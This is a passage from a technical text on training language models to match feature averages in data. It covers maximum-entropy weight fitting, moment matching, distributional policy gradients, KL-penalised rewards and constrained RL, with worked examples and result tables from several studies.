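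Dividing both sides by c gives the old constraint, so the same distributions satisfy both. The base model has not changed either, so the distribution closest to it is still p. The weight changes from λᵢ to λᵢ/c, because (λᵢ/c) × cφᵢ(y) equals λᵢφᵢ(y) for every text. If the developer records each repetition as 100 instead of 1, the weight in the example changes from −0.81 to −0.0081, and every description keeps its probability.

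Adding a constant to a feature does not change p either. It multiplies a(y) e^{λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)} by the same factor for every text, and dividing by Z removes that factor. The developer could also replace the two features with "omissions" and "omissions plus repetitions" without changing p, since fixing the averages of these also fixes the average of repetitions. As Csiszár and Shields (2004) observe in *Information Theory and Statistics*, the constraints depend only on which combinations of features they cover.

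This answers the complaint that the result depends on the convention used to scale the terms. In the penalised logP score for molecules, dividing each term by its standard deviation set the effective weights, but it would not change a distribution fitted this way.

The proof covers only exact conversions, such as from metres to feet. Length in characters is not a fixed multiple of length in words, because words vary in length, so matching one feature does not guarantee a match on the other.

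Units can also matter if the program stops before the averages match exactly. Khalifa and colleagues stopped once the sum of the squared gaps was below 0.01. For a single feature, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points if the feature is recorded as 0 or 1, but only 0.1 percentage points if it is recorded as 0 or 100.

### What a fitted weight measures

A fitted weight reflects how much correction the base model needs, even though it looks like a weight in a hand-written reward. In the example, the human texts contain omissions and repetitions equally often, but the base model omits facts more often than it repeats them. Omissions therefore need a larger correction, and their weight is 2.2 times the weight on repetitions. This does not mean that an omission is 2.2 times as bad, or that people who write restaurant descriptions think so.

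For a single feature that is either 0 or 1, with rate A in the base model and μ in the data, Dymetman gives a formula that can be written as

λ = log (μ / (1 − μ)) − log (A / (1 − A))

The weight is the difference between the log-odds in the data and in the base model. If 10% of human descriptions contain the fault, it depends on the base model as follows:

| Base model's rate | Weight |
|---|---|
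| 40% | −1.79 |
| 20% | −0.81 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | +0.75 |

Feature matching gives a weight of zero to any fault that the base model already makes as often as people do, however serious the fault is. If 1% of human descriptions and 1% of the base model's wrongly say that a dish contains no nuts, feature matching does not correct the error. If the base model makes a fault less often than people do, the weight is positive, so the fitted formula rewards the fault. This could easily happen with the restaurant data, where the human omission rate was 22%. If a base model omitted facts in only 10% of its descriptions, the fitted weight on omissions would be +0.93.

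The same data can also produce very different weights for different base models. Dymetman considers a target of 90% valid outputs. The weight on validity is about 4.4 if 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, 2.2 if half are, and 0 if 90% are. So a developer who copies a weight fitted for one model into another model's reward will usually miss the target.

A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model changes as the target moves. With a weight of −1.79, lowering the target for omissions from 10% to 9% raises the divergence by about 0.018. Fitted weights therefore measure how much further the model must depart from the base model to move each average slightly, whereas the weights in a hand-written reward set the trade-offs between faults.

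The rule that a matching rate gets a weight of zero can fail when faults are correlated. Suppose that the base model still omits facts in 40% of its descriptions and repeats them in 20%, but that 15% contain both faults. The human rates are 10% for omissions and 20% for repetitions. Reducing omissions to 10% also removes many descriptions that contain repetitions, which lowers the repetition rate to about 11%. To bring it back to 20%, the fit gives repetitions a weight of +0.74 and omissions a weight of −2.05. The weight on one feature therefore depends on which other features the developer included.

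Sometimes the individual weights are not unique. A developer might include one feature for descriptions that omit a fact and another for those that omit nothing. In the original example, weights of −1.79 and 0 on these two features give the same distribution as weights of 0 and +1.79. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* notes that this can happen whenever one feature is a linear combination of the others. The distribution p is still unique, so this is a problem only for someone interpreting the weights.

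### When no finite weight is enough

Some targets cannot be met with a finite weight. A finite weight λ multiplies the odds of a fault by e^λ, which can make the fault as rare as the developer likes but cannot eliminate it. If a fault never occurs in the data, maximum likelihood therefore pushes λ towards minus infinity. In the limit, p gives zero probability to every text with that fault and, if this is the only constraint, keeps the relative probabilities of the other texts.

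Khalifa and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted all of a model's texts to be about sport and half of them to mention a female character. Only the second target has a finite weight. They reported that capping the first target's weight at a large value gives a good approximation.

With small datasets, an infinite weight can also result from chance. A fault that occurs in 2% of human descriptions has about a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. An exact fit to a sample without the fault would forbid it. A finite limit on the weight prevents this, but the developer then has to choose the limit.

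### A test on strings of zeros and ones

Parshakova and colleagues tested whether such a fit could make up for a lack of training data. They worried that generators that choose one token at a time don't account for properties of the whole text, and so leave out facts or repeat themselves. Their Global Autoregressive Model multiplies an ordinary generator's probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, as in the formula for p. The features are called "global" because they are measured on the finished string.

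In the run mentioned earlier, the data consisted of strings with a pattern that only about one in a thousand purely random strings would contain. After training on 5,000 examples, the ordinary generator produced it in 4.5% of its strings, and often wrote fragments of it in the others. The researchers then kept this generator fixed as the base model and fitted weights for five features to the same examples:

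| Feature | Average in the data | Average in the base model | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required pattern is absent | 0 | 0.95 | −10.1 |
| String begins with 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated pattern of similar length is absent | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| Unrelated longer pattern is absent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unrelated shorter pattern is absent | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.14 |

The only large weight is on the feature that the base model got badly wrong. The weight of −0.14 in the last row, where the averages already agreed, may come from sampling error or a slight correlation with another feature.

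A weight of −10.1 divides the odds that the pattern is missing by about 24,000. Given the base model's rate, this leaves roughly one string in a thousand without the pattern. The exact weight mainly reflects when training stopped, because the pattern was never missing from the data and a perfect fit would need an infinite weight.

The fitted formula can be used to score a string but not to generate one digit by digit. The researchers therefore used a slower method to sample 20,000 strings from the fitted distribution, then trained a second ordinary generator on them. This generator produced the pattern in 95.9% of its strings, up from 4.5%. Its cross-entropy on new data was 0.47 per digit, down from 0.56, and the lowest possible value was 0.45. Most of the remaining failures probably arose in this second step, since strings from the fitted distribution should almost always contain the pattern.

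The researchers also tried data in which 10% of the strings lacked the pattern, so that a finite weight could match the average exactly. The gains were similar.

The advantage depended on the amount of data. With 500 examples, the ordinary generator's cross-entropy averaged about 24% higher than the second generator's. With 20,000 examples, the ordinary generator had learned the pattern by itself, and the fitted features no longer helped.

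The result also depended on the features. In some runs, the researchers removed the detector for the required pattern and supplied only related features, such as one for roughly the first half of the pattern. With few examples, the second generator was still better than the ordinary one, but it could no longer get close to the lowest possible cross-entropy, because fitting the weights could not make up for the missing detector.

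## Training a generator to match the features of data

A formula with fitted weights can score a text, but a generator still has to learn to write texts whose features have the right averages. Hoang and colleagues skipped the fitted formula and trained the generator directly to reduce the gap between its feature averages and those of the data, a method they called moment matching training.

### A reward that changes with the model

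The method handles one source sentence at a time. Let mᵢ be the average of feature i over the translations that the model would write for that sentence, and μᵢ the average over the human translations. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps:

loss = (m₁ − μ₁)² + … + (mₖ − μₖ)²

When the model's parameters change, each squared gap changes at 2(mᵢ − μᵢ) times the rate of mᵢ. Since mᵢ is an average over the model's own outputs, just as the average reward is, its gradient is the policy gradient with φᵢ(y) in place of R(y). Together these give

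gradient of the loss = E[2 × (sum over i of (mᵢ − μᵢ) φᵢ(y)) × ∇ log p(y | x)]

Hoang and colleagues also subtract μᵢ from φᵢ(y), which leaves the average unchanged. Training moves against this gradient, so it makes the same update as reward training with

reward(y) = −2 × (sum over i of (mᵢ − μᵢ) φᵢ(y))

This is a weighted sum of features, but the weights depend on how far the model currently is from the data. Suppose that 10% of human restaurant descriptions omit a fact. The reward for a description with an omission, compared with one without, is then:

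| Model's current omission rate | Effect of an omission on the reward |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.6 |
| 20% | −0.2 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | +0.1 |

Making 10% the only optimal rate requires a varying weight, such as one that shrinks to zero at 10% and changes sign below it.

Once the averages match, the reward is zero for every text and the matching stops changing the generator. Since a few features can't determine a whole translation, Hoang and colleagues started from a generator trained by likelihood and continued that training alongside the matching. At each step they added the likelihood update to 0.5 times the matching update. They described the matching as a supplement that could be worthwhile even if it made the training texts slightly less probable under the generator.

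### Removing the bias from the estimate

There are too many possible translations to calculate mᵢ exactly, so the program has to estimate it from samples. It also needs samples to estimate the gradient. Using the same set for both introduces a bias. Drawing a separate set for each would avoid this bias but be wasteful.

Suppose the reference has 10 words, and the model writes translations of 8, 10 or 12 words that average 10. The averages already match, so training should change nothing. But suppose the program estimates the model's average from two sampled translations. If one of them has 12 words, the estimate is 11 on average, because it includes that translation. The estimate is above 10, so the program makes the 12-word translation less probable. If one has 8 words, the estimate is 9 on average, and the program makes that translation less probable too. The model would end up writing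 10 words every time, although only the average was supposed to match.

The remedy is to compare each of the J sampled translations with an average over the other J − 1, so that no translation is part of its own benchmark. In the example, the other translation has 10 words on average, so the estimated gap and the push are both zero on average. Hoang and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased for any features and any J of at least two. They used five samples.

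The average in the data poses a different problem, because translation datasets usually have only one reference per sentence. Hoang and colleagues used that reference's feature values as μᵢ. If many similar sentences have references of different lengths, and the model treats these sentences alike, the errors cancel out and the model learns the average. But a model large enough to memorise each sentence could match each reference separately. With a yes-or-no feature such as whether the translation omits something, the model would then learn to always or never omit something for a given input, instead of doing so, say, 10% of the time.

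### Small gains in translation

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Vietnamese translation, training on about 133,000 sentence pairs. They used the two kinds of feature that had been most effective among those tested in earlier work. One was the ratio between the lengths of the source sentence and the translation. The other was a large set of dictionary features, each equal to 1 if a particular English word appears in the source and its listed translation appears in the output.

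| Training | BLEU | Matching loss before | Matching loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 28.53 | – | – |
| With the length feature | 29.17 | 0.0095 | 0.0069 |
| With the dictionary features | 29.11 | 0.738 | 0.713 |

Both gains in BLEU were statistically significant but small. A different implementation of the same kind of model scored 27.69 with likelihood training alone, so the choice of software made a larger difference than the matching did. The length loss fell by 27% and the dictionary loss by only 3%, yet the gains in BLEU were almost equal. The experiment shows that matching can help a translation model, but it didn't compare matching with reward training on the same features, and it doesn't test the claim that matching is less arbitrary than a reward.

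People made several choices besides the features and the factor of 0.5. Hoang and colleagues took the dictionary from an older translation program and removed less reliable entries, whose probabilities fell below a threshold. For the length feature, they multiplied the source length by a factor, which they set to 1, and then divided the shorter length by the longer one. A 16-word translation of a 20-word sentence gets the same value as a 25-word translation, 0.8, so matching this feature can't distinguish a translation that is too short from one that is too long.

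### Units matter again

The previous section showed that changing a feature's units does not affect the closest distribution that matches the data exactly. The squared loss has this property only if every gap can reach zero. Otherwise, the units help determine which gap remains.

Suppose that human descriptions average 20 words and 10% of them omit a fact. A small generator omits facts in 30% of its descriptions when it averages 20 words, and each extra word lowers this rate by two percentage points. It can match the length or the omission rate, but not both. The lowest squared loss then depends on how the developer records an omission:

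| Value recorded for an omission | Average length | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 words | 30.0% |
| 100 | 28.0 words | 14.0% |

In the first row, the largest possible gain on omissions is tiny compared with the loss from adding a single word, so the generator matches the length and leaves the omissions unchanged. Multiplying a feature by 100 multiplies its squared gap by 10,000. The developer may not notice that rescaling a feature changes how much it counts, just as changing a weight in a reward would.

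A mixing factor causes the same difficulty even when the generator could match every feature, because likelihood training may pull it away from an exact match. With one feature, using units ten times smaller has the same effect on the compromise as raising the factor from 0.5 to 50. Hoang and colleagues used 0.5 in both experiments, although the dictionary loss started 78 times as large as the length loss. But the factor had little effect on their results, so the sensitivity to units may have been small in practice.

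### Training towards a fitted distribution

Parshakova and colleagues first fitted the weights to obtain a target distribution p, which has the exponential form described earlier, and then separately trained a policy to imitate it. Their earlier method trained a second generator on strings drawn from p, but drawing from p is often impractical. Their new method, the distributional policy gradient, needs only P(y), the target probability before division by the constant Z.

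Using P(y) itself as the reward would be a mistake. In the earlier example about Cotto, the target with β = 1 gives the complete, incomplete and false descriptions probabilities of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06. A policy that maximised P(y) would therefore write the incomplete description every time.

To imitate p, the policy π should minimise its cross-entropy on texts from p. This means following the average of ∇ log π(y) over such texts. The program cannot draw them, but it can draw texts from another distribution q and correct for the difference:

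sum over y of p(y) ∇ log π(y) = (1/Z) × E[(P(y) / q(y)) × ∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from q

The formula is the policy gradient with R(y) replaced by P(y)/q(y). Z is the same for every text, so it only changes the size of the steps. A text has a high reward if its probability under q is lower than under the target distribution.

If q is the current policy and starts as the base model for Cotto, the three ratios are initially about 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 after division by Z, so training favours the complete description at first. As the policy approaches the target, all the ratios approach 1, so the rewards become equal and no text has an advantage. The policy therefore settles on a mixture of texts instead of a single best one.

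Parshakova and colleagues found that sampling from the current policy at every step made training unstable. They kept q fixed for a while and replaced it with the policy only when the policy predicted held-out data better. They tested this version on strings of 30 zeros and ones with a required pattern, as in their earlier work. The table compares the final policy with the generator they started from, averaged over several patterns, feature sets and random seeds:

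| Training examples | Cross-entropy, relative to the starting generator | Cross-entropy, relative to the lowest possible | Frequency of the pattern, relative to the starting generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 282 times |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 35 times |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 2.2 times |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 times |

The very large ratios in the first two rows partly reflect how rarely the starting generator produced the pattern. The method did about as well as training on strings drawn from p. Its cross-entropy was up to 2% higher, and its strings contained the pattern somewhat more often. These were small artificial problems in which the slower method also worked, so they show that the new method is sound, but not how well it works where it is most needed.

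This approach has two advantages over the squared loss. The target already includes the base model, so the developer doesn't need a factor to balance matching the features against likelihood. Once the target is fixed, the units of the features also have no effect, because the cross-entropy between p and π contains only probabilities. If the policy can't reach the target, it misses in the same way whether the developer counted an omission as 1 or 100. The developer still chooses the features, the initial q and the rule for replacing it.

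However, the data can determine a target that no generator can learn in practice. Parshakova and colleagues gave the example of a cryptographic filter. If the data were long strings whose cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the whole string, begins with 20 zeros, a program could check this property instantly, and fitting would quickly give it a large weight. But only about one random string in a million has the property, and the first half of a string gives no clue about how to continue, so a generator that writes one digit at a time has no practical way to learn the rule. Even if the fit is perfect, the generator's output will still depend on how its training fails.

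### Features from inside a language model

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, returned to the squared loss but no longer chose features such as length by hand. They froze a copy of the language model they wanted to train and used its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, as features. They took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, scaled each of the three sets to the same overall size, and joined them into one list of thousands of features. The copy stays fixed during training, whereas adversarial methods keep training a second network to find differences between the model and the data.

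Jelassi and colleagues hoped that the averages of thousands of activations would nearly determine the whole distribution. If the features were rich enough that equal averages implied equal distributions, the squared loss would be lowest only when the model's distribution matched the data's.

They called the method energy-based fine-tuning. For each context, the model writes several continuations, and the frozen copy converts these and the human continuation into features. Each continuation ŷ earns

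reward(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average of φ over the other continuations)

where y is the human continuation and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This is the reward from moment matching training, divided into two parts. The alignment term rewards similarity to the human text. The diversity term, according to the Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026), "penalizes completions that are too similar to each other".

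Without the diversity term, each text would have a fixed score, and the best policy would always write the continuation most like the reference. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the term by 0, 0.5 or 1. Without a separate likelihood loss, weakening or removing the term made the model's cross-entropy rise during training. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in models that refine a whole text in steps rather than write it from left to right. Rewarding only similarity to the references gave worse results in one kind of model and made another collapse rapidly.

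### Comparison with supervised training and checkable rewards

Jelassi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. They compared feature matching with supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on the solutions, and with reward training, which rewarded programs that passed all their tests. The table gives the best results for each method. "First choice" means the model picks the most probable token at every step.

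| Training | Solved, first choice | Solved within 16 attempts | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching slightly outperformed training with a reward for passing tests, although it never used the tests. It also predicted held-out solutions better than supervised training, which directly optimises the prediction of solutions. On raw code without questions or tests, the test-based reward was unavailable, and feature matching solved 54.8% of problems compared with 50.4% for supervised training.

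Three details of the comparison favour feature matching. Jelassi and colleagues tried nine combinations of its two main settings, but only four configurations of supervised training and two of reward training, so feature matching had more chances to produce a good result. They also trained with the checkable reward without a KL penalty, which makes the sharp rise in cross-entropy less surprising. Finally, one pass through the programming data took about 36 hours with feature matching, compared with half an hour for supervised training.

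Feature matching did not always outperform reward training either. After an initial round of supervised training, the model rewarded for passing tests solved 52.9% of problems with a single random attempt, while no version of feature matching exceeded 51.0%. Without that initial round, the rewarded model was slightly ahead on problems in programming languages absent from both methods' training, solving 53.1% with its first-choice answers, compared with 52.4% for feature matching.

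The translation experiments used a model with a billion parameters, and reward training used BLEU as the reward. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, feature matching scored 0.725, supervised training 0.717 and reward training 0.697. When reward training followed an initial round of supervised training, it had the highest BLEU, 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1, but feature matching still scored higher on COMET. As in the early experiments by Ranzato and colleagues, the clearest gain from reward training was on the score used as the reward.

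The developers set γ, the coefficient on an added cross-entropy loss, to 0, 0.03 or 0.1. The choice of γ changed how quickly cross-entropy fell but barely affected the number of programming problems solved. Even with γ = 0, the model ended with lower cross-entropy than supervised training achieved. The two objectives did not seem to conflict here, so this coefficient mattered less than most weights in a combined reward.

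The choice of features also mattered less than one might expect. Replacing the frozen copy with a network of random weights reduced performance only modestly, and a much larger trained network did not help. Averaging the activations over all the tokens, instead of using those at the last token, did much more harm. Using thousands of features may make the choice of each one less important, but it also makes the goal harder to understand and dispute than a decision to match length or omissions. It is hard to say what matching 3,000 activations means, or whether they include anything a reader cares about.

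Jelassi and colleagues also chose to compare continuations of only eight tokens for code and four for translation, with four samples for each context. The improvement in feature matching still carried over to much longer texts.

### How whitening changes the units

Some activations are much larger than others or rise and fall together, so a few of them could dominate the squared loss. Jelassi and colleagues responded with whitening, which rescales the features using their average squares and products. In its ideal form, it replaces the squared gap by

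(m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ)

where m and μ are the lists of averages in the model and the data, and Σ is a table of the average product of every pair of features under the model. For a single feature this is the squared gap divided by the average of the feature's square. If the model omits facts in 30% of its descriptions and people do so in 10%, the result is 0.04/0.3, or 0.13. Recording an omission as 100 gives 400/3,000, which is also 0.13. The units cancel, and with several features they cancel even if the developer mixes the features together.

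The choice of zero point does affect the result. If the feature is 1 for a complete description and 0 for an incomplete one, the gap is the same but the average square is 0.7, and the result falls to 0.06. Counting complete descriptions instead of incomplete ones would therefore more than halve the importance given to omissions. Dividing by the variance instead of the average square would avoid this, since the variance is 0.21 either way.

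In practice, four samples are far too few to estimate Σ for thousands of features. Jelassi and colleagues used only the part of Σ that the four samples determine, and proved that this turns the diversity term into a penalty for exact repetition. Any two continuations with different features count as completely unrelated, however similar they are. The penalty is zero if all four continuations differ, 1.33 for each continuation in a pair of duplicates, and 2 for each if all four are the same.

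The alignment term depends on how well a combination of the four samples can reproduce the features of the human text, which again depends on the units of those features. Suppose the human description mentions the price and the location. Description A mentions the price and adds a claim about parking, while B mentions the location and adds a claim about music. If each of these four details is a yes-or-no feature and A and B are the only samples, both receive an alignment reward of 1.41. If the developer records a mention of the price as 3 instead of 1, A receives 1.75 and B receives 0.97.

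Whitening with few samples therefore offers only partial protection. It also weakened the alignment term so much that Jelassi and colleagues rescaled that term separately, using the version that worked best of those they tried. They acknowledged that the resulting reward does not correspond exactly to minimising any particular loss. Whitening clearly helped training, since removing it caused one of the largest drops in performance in their tests, but this doesn't show that it removed the dependence on units.

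### Matching the answers of survey respondents

Matching can also be one part of a reward. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer surveys as particular Americans would. The model receives a person's age, party, religion and other details, reasons about a question, and chooses an answer.

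Rewarding a model for giving a person's actual answer leads to the wrong distribution of answers. If 60% of similar people choose A and 40% choose B, the model gets the most reward by always choosing A. Ma and colleagues added a reward equal to an answer's frequency among people in a demographic group minus its frequency in the model's answers for that group. This reward is positive for answers the model gives too rarely and negative for answers it gives too often. For answers with a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", they used cumulative frequencies. Like moment matching training, this method reduces the squared gap between the model's frequencies and people's.

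The total reward was

reward = 1.0 × distribution + 1.0 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

and these weights affect how closely the model can match people. Suppose the personal details give no further clue about whether someone will choose A or B. With simple policy gradient training and no KL penalty, the two answers earn the same average reward when the model chooses A 70% of the time, not 60%. Doubling the weight on distribution would bring this down to 65%. The data fix the target at 60%, but the weights decide how far the model stays from it.

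GRPO, the algorithm that Ma and colleagues used, can remove even this influence because it divides by the standard deviation of each group of rewards. Each group contains the rewards for eight answers to the same question for the same person. If the question has two possible answers and all eight are in the right format, only which answer earns the higher reward matters. The person's actual answer earns an extra point for accuracy, while the distribution reward can separate the two answers by at most twice the gap in their frequencies. Unless that gap exceeds 50 percentage points, the actual answer always earns the higher reward, and the distribution reward changes nothing. On questions with more possible answers, the distribution reward can still affect how strongly training favours each one.

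Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, the divergence between the model's answers and people's, and a correlation that shows whether groups differ from the overall average in the same ways as in the human data. These are the results for new people answering questions from the training set:

| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for everyone, no training | 46.4% | 0.0071 | 0.00 |
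| Direct training on answer distributions | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.08 |
| Reward for accuracy | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.30 |
| Rewards for accuracy and distribution | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.33 |

Adding the distribution reward cut the divergence by about a third without reducing accuracy. On new questions, it cut the divergence by 15% and barely changed accuracy. Direct training came far closer to the human frequencies but lost most of the differences between groups. It did only slightly better than ignoring the personal details, because most groups answer most questions in similar proportions.

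One survey question was how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal". The model trained with both rewards gave 51% and 25%. The model trained on accuracy alone gave 46% and 50%, which puts Republicans above Democrats. Ma and colleagues selected this example, and the improvement was much smaller on most questions.

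Ma and colleagues matched frequencies for the whole sample and for groups defined by one characteristic at a time, such as Republicans or people over 65, because combinations of characteristics had too few respondents. A model could match the frequencies for both of those groups and still be wrong about Republicans over 65. They also chose how quickly the running estimate of the model's frequencies changes and how strong the KL penalty is. They did not test other weights for the three rewards, so it is unknown how much their results depend on weighting accuracy and distribution equally.

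## KL penalties and hand-set targets

Reward training with a KL penalty and fitting weights to data have the same kind of solution, in which the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each text by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Developers who match features calculate the weights from the feature averages, while those who write a reward choose the weights first and find out the averages afterwards.

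### The best policy under a KL penalty

The earlier formula for the best policy was p(y) = a(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z. To derive it, start from the quantity that training maximises:

sum over y of π(y) r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) log (π(y) / a(y))

Taking logarithms of the formula for p and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log Z + β log (p(y) / a(y))

If we put this into the objective, the terms with a(y) cancel and leave

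β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p)

The policy does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p, so p is the only optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues supplied this proof for a result that earlier work on language models had stated without deriving. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for agents that developers cannot retrain, repeats the proof.

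If the reward is a weighted sum of features, p has the same form as the fitted distribution, with each λᵢ equal to the hand-picked weight divided by β. In the earlier example of two faults, the base model omits a fact in 40% of its descriptions and repeats one in 20%. Suppose that a developer subtracts one point for each fault. With β = 1, this divides the odds of each fault by e, or about 2.72. Other values of β give other rates:

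| β | Omission rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.8% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 3.3% |

Nobody chose any of these rates. The developer also can't reach the human rates of 10% and 10% by adjusting β, because equal penalties always divide both odds by the same number. Penalties of 1.79 and 0.81 with β = 1 would produce the human rates, but the developer has to solve the matching problem to find those penalties.

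The rates also change with the base model. If a newer model omits facts in 20% of its descriptions and repeats them in 10%, the same penalties with β = 1 lower those rates to 8.4% and 3.9%. A hand-picked weight fixes only the factor by which training changes the odds of a fault, so the final odds still depend on the base model unless a target sets them.

All this describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the base model. In that case, the stopping point takes the place of β and is no easier to interpret.

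### The reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well the evidence fits that possibility, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the base model supplies the starting probabilities, and e^{r(y)/β} is the factor that multiplies them. With a penalty of 1 for an omission and β = 1, an omission divides a text's probability by about 2.7 relative to a text without one. Halving β raises this factor to about 7.4.

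On this view, a developer first chooses a target distribution and then finds a way to approximate it. The target may not capture what people want, and even if it does, the generator may not approximate it well.

Korbak and colleagues also defended keeping a full distribution in translation, where Hoang and colleagues had suggested that one best output might be enough. A full distribution can show how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable translation is often a poor one.

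Their main argument was that the standard recipe works because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. Reward training without a KL penalty makes text degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning perform well. This is a good reason to think in terms of target distributions, but it doesn't justify any particular target, because any reward can serve as evidence, including one that penalises two faults equally for no reason. They acknowledged that their view offers little guidance on settings, which include β.

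### Asking for half

Khalifa and colleagues chose the averages instead. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. They set a target of 50% and fitted the weight that met it with the smallest KL divergence from this model. They then trained a generator to imitate the reweighted distribution, using the distributional policy gradient described earlier. In a separate run they set targets for four professions at once.

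| Subject of the biography | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

They also combined the two kinds of requirement. Every biography had to be about one profession, and half of them had to be about women:

| Required profession | Share before | Share after | Women after |
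|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The averages all moved toward their targets, but most stopped well short. The loose rule for ending the search for the weights may be part of the reason. Its tolerance of 10 percentage points for a single feature could account for most of the 13 points missing from the first target. It cannot explain the result for the four professions, where the squared gaps add up to almost five times the tolerance, so training the generator probably caused much of the shortfall.

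Another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues supports this explanation. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and used most of them for ordinary likelihood training. When the model best predicted held-out texts, only 56% of its own output contained the word. More training raised that share, but by then the model was memorising its examples. A generator can therefore miss a target of 100% even when it learns directly from texts that all meet it.

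Korbak and colleagues did not test reward-based methods on targets such as making 50% of biographies about women, because a reward alone cannot express them. But with a KL penalty and β = 1, a bonus of about 2.53 for each biography of a woman makes 50% the only optimal share. This bonus equals the fitted weight, so a developer has to fit the weight before expressing the target as a reward.

### Comparison with reward training

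Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with reward training on 17 requirements that apply to every text, such as containing the word "Paris" or sounding positive. For such requirements, a natural reward is 1 for each text that meets the requirement. They tried this reward with and without a KL penalty, and also the unnormalised target probability P(y) as a reward.

Without a penalty, the policy soon met the requirement almost every time, but its text was repetitive. One "very positive" sample began "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". With P(y) as the reward, all 10,000 samples for that requirement were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. With the KL penalty, that sentence made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples and another made up 3,560.

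The last result is surprising because the best policy preserves the base model's relative probabilities among texts with equal rewards, and GPT-2 does not write the same sentence nearly half the time when it writes positive text. The repetition therefore arises because training failed to reach the target, rather than from the target itself. The Bayesian reading makes it possible to distinguish the two.

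Across the 17 requirements, training with the KL penalty met the requirement slightly more often than the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but it was less stable and produced less varied output. Their method was still improving when they stopped training, and it had not reached 100% on average.

### Limits with a weight that adapts

Constrained reinforcement learning also starts from a number that a person chooses. It keeps one quantity as the reward and sets a limit on the average of another, called the cost. The usual method combines them into

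average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and adjusts λ during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the policy has more reason to reduce the cost. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, spells out one such rule:

new log λ = old log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

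where α sets the speed. Suppose that the developer in the two-fault example limits omissions to 10%, with α = 1 and β = 1, and that the policy reaches its optimum after every update. With λ at 1, omissions run at 19.7%, so λ rises to 1.10. With λ at 2, omissions run at 8.3%, so λ falls to 1.93. It settles at 1.79, the weight that feature matching also finds.

A 10% limit on omissions differs from a 10% feature-matching target if the base model already omits facts in only 5% of its descriptions. Feature matching would reward omissions to raise the rate to 10%, while training with a limit lets λ drop to zero, so the constraint doesn't affect the rate.

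*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a limit on harm to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers on each quality separately. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when giving a single overall preference, so combining aims seems to be hard for people too. One model was trained to score helpfulness, which served as the reward, and another to score harm, which served as the cost. A cost above zero means an answer is probably harmful.

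"Safe RLHF" starts from the requirement that every answer have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so the paper limits the average cost instead and adds a hand-set number, d, to make the limit stricter or looser. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on its test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful.

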